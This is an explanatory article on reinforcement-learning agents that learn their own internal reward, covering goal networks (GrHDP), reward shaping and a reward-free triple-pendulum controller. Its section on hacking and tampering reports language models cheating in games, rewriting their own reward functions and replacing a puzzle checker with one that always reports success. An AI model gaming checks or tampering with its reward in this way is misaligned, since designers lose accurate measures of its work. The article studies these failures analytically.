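# Agents that learn their own internal reward: designs, assumptions and failures

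## Reward, value and policy in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many trials it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Programs have learned to play backgammon and balance poles on moving carts this way, and AI companies now use reinforcement learning for part of their language models' training.

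An engineer usually writes a rule that sets the reward for each task, for example 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Many tasks have no simple score, or have one that nobody can measure at every step. Some researchers have therefore built agents that compute their own reward from the state of their surroundings, their actions or their outputs, and learn to maximise it.

An *external reward* is a number that the environment or a human supplies at each step to score the last action. An *internal reward* is a number that the agent computes itself and learns to maximise; many papers call it "intrinsic reward". The *designer's objective* is what the agent's builders want it to do, whether or not any signal expresses it.

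### States, actions and return

At each time step, the agent reads a state, which is the information it has about its situation, such as the angle and speed of a pole. A policy maps that state to an action. The action changes the state, and a reward follows.

The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

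G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A robot is three moves from its charging dock. Each of the first two moves uses energy and brings a reward of −1. The third puts the robot on the dock and brings a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from the start is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. After one move the remaining return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and after two moves it is 10.

Suppose the robot could instead stop at the start for an immediate reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, going to the dock is better. With γ = 0.5, the return from the dock route falls to 1, so stopping is better. The designer's choice of discount factor can therefore change the best behaviour even when every reward stays the same.

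### The actor-critic loop

The full return is known only at the end of a task, and in a long task an agent cannot wait until then to learn from its first move. Actor-critic methods avoid this wait by training an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates the value of each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its current policy. In modern systems the actor and critic are usually neural networks.

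The loop runs as follows. In state s the actor picks an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ and a reward r arrives. There are now two estimates of the same quantity: the old one, V(s), and a newer one, r + γV(s′), which contains one piece of real data. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means the step turned out better than the critic had predicted. The critic moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the newer estimate. The actor uses the same δ to adjust its policy, making the action more likely in that state if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A common form of the update is θ ← θ + αδ∇ln π(a|s,θ), where θ is the actor's weights, α is a small step size and π(a|s,θ) is the probability of the action. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable.

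In the robot example, the critic's estimates start at zero and move halfway towards the newer estimate at each update, and the robot keeps to the route to the dock.

| Critic's estimate of the return | At the start | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first run | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| After the second run | −0.98 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| In the long run | 6.2 | 8 | 10 |

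On the first run, only the last move produces a positive error. On the second run, the middle move also produces one, because it now leads to a state with a value of 5. On the third run, the first move does as well. The estimates eventually settle at the returns worked out above, and the error is then zero at every step.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, liken the value function to what psychologists call secondary reward. A stimulus that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding itself, but it stops being rewarding if food no longer follows. A critic's estimates depend on reward in much the same way. If a fault sets the value of the robot's middle state to 100, the first move produces an error of 82.8, and the faulty estimate misleads the actor for a while. But when the robot leaves the middle state, the error is −1 + 9 − 100 = −92,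 and the estimate starts to fall back towards 8.

Training can correct the critic's predictions of reward, but it does not correct the reward itself. If the rule that computes the reward wrongly gives a reward of 100 for reaching the middle state, the critic will learn to predict the 100 accurately and the actor will learn to collect it. More training on that reward only makes the agent better at the wrong thing.

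### Reward from inside the "organism"

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment supplies both the state and the reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Singh, Barto and Chentanez split the environment in two. The external environment is the world, which supplies only sensations. The internal environment is everything inside the animal or robot except the learning component, and it includes the part that issues the reward. Their diagram labels the internal environment and the learning agent together as the "organism".

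The agent's internal environment, which produces its rewards, is modelled on the animal brain, where reward signals depend on blood sugar, memories and accumulated knowledge as well as the senses. A pat on the head can still be a reward in this design, because the internal environment converts the sensation into a reward of some size. Singh and colleagues wanted one motivational system that an agent could carry from task to task, so that nobody had to handcraft a new reward for every problem.

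Their diagram labels the part that issues reward the "critic", which is unfortunate because the word is also used for the part that predicts return. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, separates the two uses. The critic that predicts return is inside the learning agent, and the critic that issues reward is in the agent's environment, even when both are inside the same robot. It is simpler to use "critic" only for the part that predicts return.

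The 2004 paper tested the idea in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent had an eye, a hand and a movable marker. Whenever the light or sound in the room changed, the agent began to learn a skill for producing that change, along with a model that predicted when the skill would succeed. The internal reward was τ(1 − P), where τ is a constant and P is, roughly, the probability the model had assigned to the change. A surprising change therefore produced a reward of almost τ. As the agent learned to produce the change reliably, P rose, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something else. It mastered the light switch early and only late in training learned to make the monkey cry out, which required a dark room, music and a ringing bell, and took a sequence of 14 actions.

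In a second test, two agents learned a task that gave an external reward each time the monkey cried out. One agent received only that reward, while the other also received the internal reward and learned the task much more easily, averaged over 100 repetitions. This is good evidence that an internal reward can help an agent find a rare external one. It provides little evidence about how an agent would serve a designer's objective without the external reward, because that reward was available throughout.

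Singh and colleagues also decided which events the playroom agent would find interesting, and they describe its notions of salient events as "intrinsic or hardwired". They chose changes of light and sound, so a ball that rolled past the bell without ringing it earned nothing. They also wrote the reward formula and set τ. They intended the salient events to be independent of any particular task, but they designed the room as well, and every important step towards making the monkey cry out happens to change the light or the sound there. The same reward would have been of little use in a room where those steps changed neither.

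Something must therefore still determine how the agent computes its reward. In animals, evolution did this. A designer can use an automatic search to choose the reward function, as the 2010 paper did, but must then write the measure the search uses to rank candidates.

### What an internal reward can be made from

Barto points out that a robot's memories, its beliefs, its model of the world and even its current policy and value function can all feed into its reward. He also doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic reward can be cleanly separated, since curiosity needs objects in the world and the pleasure of food depends on hunger. For an engineer, it matters more in practice what ties the reward to the designer's objective, and designs differ a good deal in how they do this.

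The oldest approach uses a fixed formula to compute reward from the agent's own state. It dates back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who held that animals learn whatever reduces a bodily need. Singh and colleagues (2010) describe how builders of artificial agents often have the machine monitor variables such as fuel level or temperature, and reward it for reducing any deficit. If a robot's battery should be at 80 percent, charging it from 50 to 60 percent might earn 10 points. The formula itself ties the reward to the designer's objective, and anyone can read and check it. The playroom reward is a mixed case, because its formula was fixed but one of its terms came from a model that the agent was still learning.

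Other designs replace the reward formula with a learned network tied to a stated goal. One example is the goal network, a third neural network alongside the actor and critic. It outputs the internal reward from the state and action, and the designer supplies the target value. The designer no longer has to specify how much each intermediate state is worth, but has to trust that learning will produce sensible values.

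An agent can also use its own confidence or judgement as the reward. For example, a language model may answer the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct (a pseudo-label) and earn reward for each attempt that matches it. No outside source supplies the correct answer, so the reward's accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is. If most attempts give the same wrong answer, training reinforces it.

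### Hacking, tampering and misspecification

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the designer's objective. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls can earn it by hanging up on difficult customers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule itself is flawed, as with the bonus, and the remedy is to reward something else. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, such as a bug that lets a player skip a game level, and the remedy is to fix the environment.

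Current language models hack rewards, though the rate depends heavily on the setting. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played text games in which they could cheat. Most cheated more often as the games became harder, and an instruction to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark with exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning. That comparison covers only one model family, and the survey advises against combining different kinds of hacking into one rate.

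*Reward tampering*, or wireheading, is reward hacking by changing the reward function or its inputs instead of changing the world as intended. Drug use is an everyday example, because the drug acts directly on the brain's reward system and the user can feel pleasure without achieving anything that would normally bring it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) classifies drug use as tampering with the reward function. Its example of tampering with the inputs is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving.

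They also model the problem with a simple grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks that it observes in a goal area. Certain squares add a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds. In their analysis, an agent has an incentive to tamper when it can do so and doing so raises the observed reward.

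If the policy and the reward function read the same observations, an agent that falsifies them to raise its reward also deprives its policy of accurate information, which weakens the incentive to falsify them. Giving the reward function separate sensors removes that restraint. Barto assumes that the learning agent cannot fully control the source of its reward. In software, however, the agent and that source may be files on the same computer, so the designer has to make the assumption true.

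Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents of their day lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their reward. There is now some evidence of this ability in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than one in a hundred trials, under artificial training conditions, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. The benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) includes a clearer case, in which a model that is supposed to solve a number puzzle replaces the checking function with one that always reports success. In all these experiments the score came from outside the model, so they show that models can tamper with a reward, but not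 how often agents that compute their own reward would do so.

A *misspecified internal objective* is an internal reward that, even without tampering, is maximised by behaviour the designer did not want. A sweet tooth is a familiar example. Taste guides people towards food, but eating what tastes best can damage their health even when the tongue and brain work as they evolved to. The battery formula can fail in the same way. If it rewards every recharge and deducts nothing when the charge falls, the best policy is to drain and recharge the battery repeatedly.

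A robot that learns this cycle is reward hacking, but the fault was in the formula before the robot learned anything. A weaker learner might never have exposed it. Locking the reward code would not help, because the robot does not change the code. The internal reward would also keep rising during training, so the designer would have to watch the robot or measure its work separately to notice the problem.

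## A goal network that turns sparse rewards into a continuous signal

An agent in a maze may make dozens of moves before it reaches the exit. If the designer sets the reward to 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, the agent learns little from most of those moves. Haibo He, an electrical engineer at the University of Rhode Island, and his colleagues built a controller called goal representation heuristic dynamic programming (GrHDP) to address this problem. It uses the external reward at every step to train a goal network, and its critic learns from the goal network's output instead of the external reward.

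GrHDP comes from adaptive dynamic programming (ADP), a branch of control engineering in which neural networks approximate the value and the policy while the machine runs. Its standard method, heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), is close to the actor-critic loop. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a common two-network version. The critic estimates the total future cost, since control engineers often minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. The actor learns to choose actions that bring the critic's output to a target that represents success. This critic takes both the state and the action as inputs, so the program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the critic's output and adjust the actor accordingly.

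*A hierarchical learning architecture with multiple-goal representations based on adaptive dynamic programming* (He and Liu, 2010) added a "reference network" to this pair and described its output as a secondary reinforcement signal. *A three-network architecture for on-line learning and optimization* (He, Ni and Fu, 2012) tested a three-network controller on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and balancing a pendulum with three links. Later papers call the reference network the goal network.

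### What the three networks learn

*Heuristic dynamic programming with internal goal representation* (Ni and He, 2013) gives the equations in full and applies them to a maze. The state is the agent's two coordinates. The action network, or actor, has one output for each of the four directions, and the agent moves in the direction with the largest output.

| Network | Inputs in the maze | Output | Error that training reduces |
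|---|---|---|---|
| Goal network | Two coordinates, four direction values | Internal reward s | e_g(k) = γs(k) − [s(k−1) − r(k)] |
| Critic | The same six numbers, and s | Value J | e_c(k) = γJ(k) − [J(k−1) − s(k)] |
| Actor | Two coordinates | Four direction values | e_a(k) = J(k) − U_c |

Here k is the time step, r is the external reward and γ is the discount factor. Gradient descent adjusts each network's weights in small steps that reduce half the square of its error.

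Ni and He define the internal reward as the discounted sum of the external rewards still to come:

s(k) = r(k+1) + γr(k+2) + γ²r(k+3) + …

If the goal network's outputs fit this definition, its previous output, s(k−1), equals the reward that has just arrived plus γ times its new output. The goal error is that sum minus the previous output. Suppose γ is 0.9, the previous output was 0.5, the last move earned no reward and the new output is 0.8. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the two outputs are inconsistent estimates of future reward.

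The critic's error has the same structure, with s in place of r. The value J(k) = s(k+1) + γs(k+2) + γ²s(k+3) + … is therefore the discounted sum of future internal rewards. The external reward affects the critic only through the goal network.

The actor's error is the difference between the critic's estimate, J, and the ultimate goal, U_c, a target value set by the designer. Ni and He say the actor aims to maximise total reward, and they set U_c to 1 in the maze. But training reduces the squared error, so it penalises a J above U_c as much as one equally far below it. The actor therefore maximises J only if J never exceeds U_c.

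The program updates the goal network first, then the critic, then the actor. The goal network gets up to 25 rounds of weight changes, stopping early if its error falls below a threshold. Its weights then stay fixed while the critic gets up to 20 rounds and the actor up to 30.

The goal error can be rearranged as r(k) + γs(k) − s(k−1), which is the temporal-difference error that an ordinary critic uses. The goal network is therefore a critic that predicts the return from the external reward. It differs from an ordinary critic in that a second critic treats its prediction as reward and adds it up again.

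In GrHDP, the external reward r ties the internal reward s to the designer's objective. Because r is part of the goal error, training can correct s if it predicts reward that never arrives. Without r, the error would be γs(k) − s(k−1), which a goal network could reduce to zero by outputting zero in every state. The 2018 version has no external reward, so it has to rely on U_c instead.

### The maze test

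The maze was an open 10-by-10 grid with the goal in one corner. Reaching the goal earned 1 and leaving the grid earned −0.2, and either one ended the trial. Any other move earned 0. Ni and He compared GrHDP with HDP, the same controller without a goal network, over 10 independent runs of 500 trials each. Both controllers used the same learning rates for the parts they shared, began with small random weights from the same range and started their trials from the same sequence of cells. If the agent had already taken one direction from a cell more than 30 times, the program chose another direction at random, so that the agent would learn from both failures and successes.

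After each trial, the program rescaled the controller's learned values to between 0 and 1 and compared them with a reference table. Ni and He based the table only on distance to the goal. A cell one step from the goal has a value of 1, and the value falls by 0.05 with each further step, to 0.15 in the opposite corner. The score was half the sum of the squared differences over all cells.

GrHDP's error fell faster and settled at a lower level than HDP's, and its learned values rose smoothly towards the goal. Ni and He show this in curves averaged over the ten runs, but give no figures for the final error or the variation between runs. The extra network also increased computing time. Over the first 200 trials, GrHDP's weight changes took 0.023 seconds per trial, about 44 percent more than HDP's 0.016.

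The result is modest evidence for the design. The score measures how closely a table of values resembles one drawn up by hand, and the paper does not report how often the agent reached the goal or how many steps it took. Two tables with very different scores can still lead to the same moves. GrHDP also had more weights than HDP and more rounds of training per step. A fairer comparison would have given HDP a larger critic and the same amount of computation. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the internal reward or the additional capacity helped.

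Two other studies tested the approach more widely. *Goal representation heuristic dynamic programming on maze navigation* (Ni, He and colleagues, 2013) used two flat mazes and one three-dimensional maze, and again found that GrHDP learned better than HDP. It also ran Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), two standard methods that estimate the return of each action in each state. *Reinforcement learning control based on multi-goal representation using hierarchical heuristic dynamic programming* (Ni, He and colleagues, 2012) passed the external reward through several goal networks in turn, and the resulting controller balanced a ball on a beam, with and without noise. All these tests kept the external reward.

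### What the convergence proofs cover

*A Theoretical Foundation of Goal Representation Heuristic Dynamic Programming* (Zhong, Ni and He, 2016) supplies the main theory. It proves that the internal reward stays within bounds and that the performance index, the long-run total that the controller optimises, converges to its optimal value monotonically, moving in only one direction. It also proves that an admissible control exists, meaning a policy that stabilises the system at a finite total cost.

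The results hold "under certain conditions". *Convergence analysis of GrDHP-based optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear system* (2016), by the same three authors, gives an example for a related design that also uses the derivatives of the value. It assumes that the system is controllable and stabilisable. Roughly, this means that some sequence of actions can move the machine between any two states, and some policy can bring it to rest and keep it there. A cart with a pole may meet these conditions, but a robot that can break its own arm does not, because no action returns it to its unbroken state.

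*A boundedness theoretical analysis for GrADP design* (Ni, Zhong and He, 2015) shows that the estimated value in the maze comes within an arbitrarily small distance of the expected value. The bound on the internal reward s is less informative for the 2013 maze program, because the goal network's output function already keeps s between −1 and 1.

These theorems address the concern that three networks learning from one another will never settle, but they leave open whether the controller earns the best return from the external reward, which is what the designer wanted. If the performance index is the J defined above, a controller that reaches the best possible J has maximised a sum of internal rewards. The two goals share a best policy only if J ranks policies as the external reward does.

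### Summing the reward twice

J does not always do so, because s already sums future reward and J sums s again. The derivation below is mine and does not appear in Ni and He's paper.

Suppose an agent reaches the goal in n steps and its only external reward is 1 on arrival. On a path of three steps with γ = 0.9, the internal rewards are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, rising as the agent gets closer to the goal. The return discounts the second reward by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, so each of the three terms is 0.81 and the total is 2.43. In general, a path of n steps has n equal terms of γ^(n−1), which gives an internal return of nγ^(n−1), while the return from the external reward is only γ^(n−1).

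From a cell next to the goal, the agent can reach it in one step or take a detour, which always takes an odd number of steps on a grid with four directions of movement.

| Steps to the goal | Ordinary return, γ = 0.9 | Sum of internal rewards, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 3.28 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 3.87 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 3.43 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 1.99 |

The ordinary return is highest for the direct route, but the double sum is highest for a nine-step walk, at nearly four times its value for the direct route. This is because the agent receives internal reward at every step on its way to the goal, and a longer route has more steps. Beyond nine or ten steps, discounting outweighs this effect and the total falls. Ni and He's formula for J starts one step later, at s(k+1), so taken literally it gives (n−1)γ^(n−2), which peaks at ten or eleven steps.

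The incentive is stronger if the agent's behaviour changes faster than the goal network can learn. Suppose the network has learned the correct s for an agent that always heads straight for the goal. If the agent now steps back and forth between the cell next to the goal and the one behind it, it collects 0.81 and 0.9 in turn, for a discounted total of about 8.5, compared with 1 for walking into the goal. This loop should not last, because no external reward arrives and an accurate goal network would lower its output towards zero. The nine-step detour is not corrected this way, because the agent does reach the goal in the end and every value of s along the way is accurate.

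Stacking goal networks, as the ball-and-beam controller does, could make the problem worse. If each network sums the output of the one before it, the peak at γ = 0.9 moves from about ten steps with one network to about 18 with two.

This effect does not appear in Ni and He's results. With γ = 0.9 and exact double sums, the cells beside the goal would have the lowest values on the grid, but the values their controller learned rise towards the goal. The paper doesn't give γ, and a small value would remove most of the effect. At γ = 0.5, paths of one, two and three steps are worth 1, 1 and 0.75. The actor's target also matters, because with U_c at 1, the actor would learn to lower a J of 3.87.

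The networks probably also stayed far from the values they were meant to learn. The internal reward s should be 1 for a move into the goal, whatever γ is, but in Ni and He's histogram it stays within about 0.2 of zero and is negative almost as often as positive. The program halved the learning rates every ten trials, so by trial 100 they were about a thousandth of their starting values.

The direction of the weight changes may have contributed. An ordinary critic moves its older estimate towards the newer one. Ni and He's equations instead take the gradient through the newer output, s(k), and hold the older one fixed. When the agent reaches the goal with both outputs at zero, the error is 1, and the weight change lowers the output at the goal instead of raising the output for the move that led there. The network can therefore reduce its error without learning that the last move was good.

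So the fault is in the definitions, and the maze test doesn't show whether a trained controller would act on it. Counting the agent's steps to the goal, with γ stated, would settle this. The paper also gives the actor and critic learning rates in two places, with the values swapped, so anyone repeating the test will have to guess some of the settings.

In balancing tasks the double sum can be harmless. If the reward is 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it falls, a policy that never lets the pole fall scores 0 under either sum, and any policy that lets it fall scores less. The best policy therefore stays the same as long as the controller can keep the pole up. Mazes are different because the agent is certain to collect the reward eventually, and only the delay distinguishes a good path from a bad one.

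### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers had met this kind of problem before GrHDP in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to a task to guide the learner. One agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs in shaping to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them.

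The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. A move from state x to state x′ then earns its usual external reward plus a bonus:

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

A move to a state with a higher potential usually brings a positive bonus, and moving back brings a penalty at least as large. In the sum of discounted bonuses along a path, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If the potential is zero at the goal, every route from the same starting cell to the goal gets the same total bonus, so the ranking of the routes does not change.

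Suppose the potential is 1 in the cell next to the goal, 0.9 in the cell behind it and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.9 again. Walking straight in earns the external reward of 1 and a bonus of −1, for a total of 0. Stepping back first earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, returning earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and walking in then adds 0, so the detour totals −0.19. The direct route is ahead by 0.19, the same margin as without the bonus, when the returns are 1 and 0.81. Under GrHDP's double sum, the detour would score 2.43 and the direct route 1.

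*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that a bonus of this form preserves the best policy whatever potential the designer chooses. A badly chosen potential may still slow learning. The paper also proves that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor or adding a constant, may produce a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the task.

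GrHDP's internal reward does not have the protective, potential-based form. In effect, the goal network learns a potential and gives the agent its full value at every step, without subtracting the potential of the state the agent leaves. A potential-based version would need little change. If s serves as the potential, the external reward plus the bonus is r(k) + γs(k) − s(k−1), which is the goal error e_g that the controller already computes. Feeding e_g to the critic in place of s would remove the double sum. The 1999 theorem's guarantee would not quite carry over, because it concerns a fixed potential over states, while s also depends on the action and changes during training. Ni and He's maze test did not include this variant.

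Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner without one whose initial Q-values are set from the potential. Q-values are the learner's estimates of the return for each action in each state. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess at these returns, which can save the learner time, and the external reward corrects it where it is wrong.

Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested the method on a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics add direct bonuses that can change the best policy. Studies that found faster learning with potentials had mostly used grid worlds or small systems.

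The guarantee also holds when the designer specifies the wrong external reward. If Ni and He had put the reward of 1 in the wrong corner of the maze, a potential-based bonus would still have preserved the best route to that corner. If a controller receives no external reward, there is no original policy for the theorem to preserve.

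## Balancing a triple pendulum without a reward from the environment

GrHDP's goal network learns from an external reward at every step. *Learning Without External Reward* (He and Zhong, 2018) keeps the goal network but removes that reward. The controller receives only the state from the environment and sends back only an action. The designer also gives it an ultimate goal, U_c.

He and Zhong introduce the problem with a monkey learning to add. A trainer shows it two cards, each with the number 1 on it, and gives it a banana if it picks a card with a 2 from a box. The monkey knows no arithmetic, but it can learn from the banana which choice was right. He and Zhong ask whether an agent could still learn if the trainer were absent or could not give this feedback.

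In the card task, the monkey would need to get the answer some other way, and a target such as "pick the 2" would reveal the whole solution. Balancing is a more favourable case because the target describes only the position the machine should hold, and the controller still has to discover which pushes will keep it there.

### How the ultimate goal replaces the reward

As in GrHDP, the goal network computes the internal reward from the state x(t) and the action a(t) at each time step t:

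s(t) = f(x(t), a(t))

Training changes the function f, which starts out arbitrary because the controller has no prior knowledge of the task. The critic again learns the discounted sum of these rewards:

V(t) = s(t) + γs(t+1) + γ²s(t+2) + … = s(t) + γV(t+1)

If the goal network learns to output 0 for an upright pole and negative numbers for a tilting one, the actor should learn to choose pushes that right the pole quickly. The 2018 controller trains the goal network in a new way. It compares the effect of an action with the ultimate goal in what He and Zhong call "a common reference frame", instead of checking s against an external reward. For the pendulum they set U_c to 0, because all the state variables are near zero when the pendulum is balanced.

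Zero has this meaning only because the engineer measures the angles from the vertical and the cart's position from the balance point on the track. If the engineer measured the angles from the horizontal, an angle of zero would describe a pole lying flat.

The comparison must also involve the state, because networks that only had to match zero could output zero everywhere, whether the poles were standing or had fallen. For U_c to serve as a reward, the goal network's training has to use some measure of how far the state is from zero, or of whether the attempt has failed.

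A target combined with such a measure is close to the hand-made rewards that He and Zhong want to avoid. They list three common kinds: a binary signal of 0 for success and −1 for failure, a more informative signal with the values 0, −0.4 and −1, and a quadratic function of the states and actions. One quadratic reward would be minus a weighted sum of the squared state variables, which is also 0 at the balance point and negative everywhere else. The engineer must choose the weights, which determine how many centimetres of drift are as bad as one degree of tilt. With U_c, the engineer writes only the target and leaves those trade-offs to the goal network, although a target of zero contains no information about which trade-offs are right.

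*Where do goals come from?* (2014) works in the opposite direction, deriving a goal from a reward. Its method, latent goal analysis, learns one function that estimates the goal from the agent's situation and another that estimates what the agent's action has achieved. It fits the two functions so that the relation between their outputs explains the reward. In one test, the agent rewarded itself for seeking information, and the functions came to represent the positions of an object and of the agent's hand. The agent then used them to practise reaching, and learned to touch the object consistently. This supports the idea that a goal and a reward can carry much the same information, but the agent already had a reward in that test.

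### The cart and its three poles

A triple-link inverted pendulum has three poles joined end to end, with the lowest hinged to a cart on a track. The controller can only push the cart, so a single force has to steady all three poles, and a push that straightens one can tip another. In 2012, He and colleagues used the same task and described it as a popular benchmark.

The state has eight variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the angle and angular velocity of each of the three poles. The action network takes the state as input, the goal network takes the state and the action, and the critic takes the state, the action and the internal reward. The layer sizes (inputs-hidden units-outputs) are 8-14-1 for the action network, 9-14-1 for the goal network and 10-16-1 for the critic. Together the networks have 442 connection weights, not counting any bias terms, which is tiny by current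 standards.

A run succeeded if the controller learned to balance the pendulum within a set number of trials. This criterion is separate from the internal reward, so the controller could not succeed just by producing high internal rewards. In He and Zhong's simulation, 92 percent of runs succeeded, after an average of 1,071.6 trials. In a typical run, the cart and all three poles stayed within a small range of the balance point.

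| | Self-learning controller | Traditional ADP | GrHDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Average trials to success | 1,071.6 | 1,194 | 571.4 |
| Needs an external reward | No | Yes | Yes |

He and Zhong took the figures for the other two controllers from earlier papers. The traditional controller learned from the reward that takes the values 0, −0.4 and −1.

The self-learning controller has the lowest success rate, but its successful runs took about 10 percent fewer trials on average than those of traditional ADP. Those averages exclude failed runs, and including them shrinks the advantage. If an engineer abandoned each failed run at 2,000 trials and started again until one succeeded, the self-learning controller would need about 1,246 trials per success and traditional ADP about 1,256. With a limit of 3,000, the figures would be about 1,332 and 1,287. Traditional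 ADP would need fewer trials at limits above roughly 2,200.

Chance could also explain part of the difference in success rates. If each percentage came from 100 runs, chance could easily produce a gap between 92 and 97 successes, but it would be less likely to produce one between 92 and 99.

He and Zhong attribute the lower success rate to the extra work of learning what the reward is, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because GrHDP also learns an internal reward and has the best results in the table. In these results, removing the external reward lowers the success rate by seven percentage points and nearly doubles the number of trials. This is a rough estimate, since experiments from separate papers may differ in their starting positions, trial limits and learning rates.

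### What one balancing task can show

The test shows that a controller can learn a difficult balancing task from a target, without a reward from the environment at each step. It is weaker evidence that learning the reward was worthwhile, because the table does not include the same controller with a fixed reward formula, such as minus the sum of the squared state variables. That formula needs the same knowledge of where zero is. If it worked as well in fewer trials, the goal network would have added training time for no benefit.

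In another useful experiment, the engineer could move the target by measuring the cart's position from a point half a metre to the left. If the controller follows the target, the cart would settle at the new point, but if it has only learned to keep the poles from falling, the cart might balance anywhere on the track. In He and Zhong's typical run, the cart stayed near its balance point, which is some evidence that the target guides the behaviour.

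Comparing the internal reward in successful and failed runs would also help. A low internal reward in the failed runs would suggest that the goal network identified bad states but the actor could not escape them. A high one would mean that the controller had learned to reward itself for failing, so its internal objective was misspecified. The first problem calls for a better learner and the second for a better way of training the goal network.

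Balancing is also unusually well suited to a single target, because all eight variables can be near zero at the same time and the whole task is to keep them there. Many tasks have no such target. He and Zhong illustrate their idea with a battery-powered robot that collects trash and must decide when to return to its charger. There is no obvious state in which the robot has collected enough, and it can't collect while it charges. In their description, the robot decides from its position and speed, which don't indicate how much charge is left. A goal network with only those inputs could not learn to assign charging a higher value when the battery is low.

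Engineers can also balance a triple pendulum without trial-and-error learning. *Nonlinear optimal control of a triple link inverted pendulum* describes a controller designed by numerical optimisation, with the machine's physical limits and a stability criterion as constraints. The controller stabilised a custom-built pendulum in real time. This method relies on knowing the machine's dynamics, so a learning controller would be most useful for machines whose dynamics nobody knows well.

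On such a machine, 1,072 trials would take almost 18 hours at one minute each, including the time to set the poles upright again. In *Intelligent Robot Manipulation Requires Self Directed Learning*, Chen (2026) notes that robots learning from their own experience also have nobody to reset the scene after each attempt and no explicit, noise-free reward. The 2018 design addresses the missing reward, but something still has to reset the pendulum between trials.

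Sensor errors would also matter more on a real machine. If an angle sensor read zero when a pole was leaning by two degrees, the target would be off by the same two degrees. The controller would then try to hold the pole at an angle where it stays up only if the cart keeps accelerating.

### A goal network for rewards that go missing

A later design, from *Self-Model-Free Learning Versus Learning With External Rewards in Information Constrained Environments* (Sahoo and Vamvoudakis, 2024), uses a goal network as a backup for the external reward. The agent normally receives its reward over a communication channel, which may lose data or which an attacker may jam. When the reward arrives, the agent learns from it and can update the goal network. When the reward is missing, the critic learns from the goal network's reconstruction of it.

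The goal network therefore has a real quantity to estimate, and an error that builds up while the channel is down can shrink once rewards resume. The 2018 controller has no such correction. Sahoo and Vamvoudakis also guarantee that the system's equilibrium remains stable when a fraction of the rewards is missing, but a stable controller can still perform worse than the best one.

An unsigned online summary of the paper describes simulations of a mass on a spring and of an F-16 fighter jet. The controllers stabilized both systems, but the cost was lowest when every external reward arrived and highest when none did. The summary is a weak source for details, but this pattern fits the pendulum figures, where the controller without external reward also had the lowest success rate.

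### Agents that choose their own goals

In He and Zhong's method, the designer chooses one target and the controller trains only for that target. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) let the agent choose its own targets during training. The agent practises reaching many observations, and a user can later tell it which one to reach.

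Before each attempt, the agent's program selects a goal observation, such as one cell of a grid, and adds it to the policy's input. A fixed rule then checks whether the agent has reached the goal. In a grid, the agent's observation must match the goal exactly, and in a continuous environment it must come within a normalised distance of 0.1 of the goal. The attempt ends when the agent succeeds. The internal reward comes from this rule instead of a trained network, so learning cannot change what counts as success.

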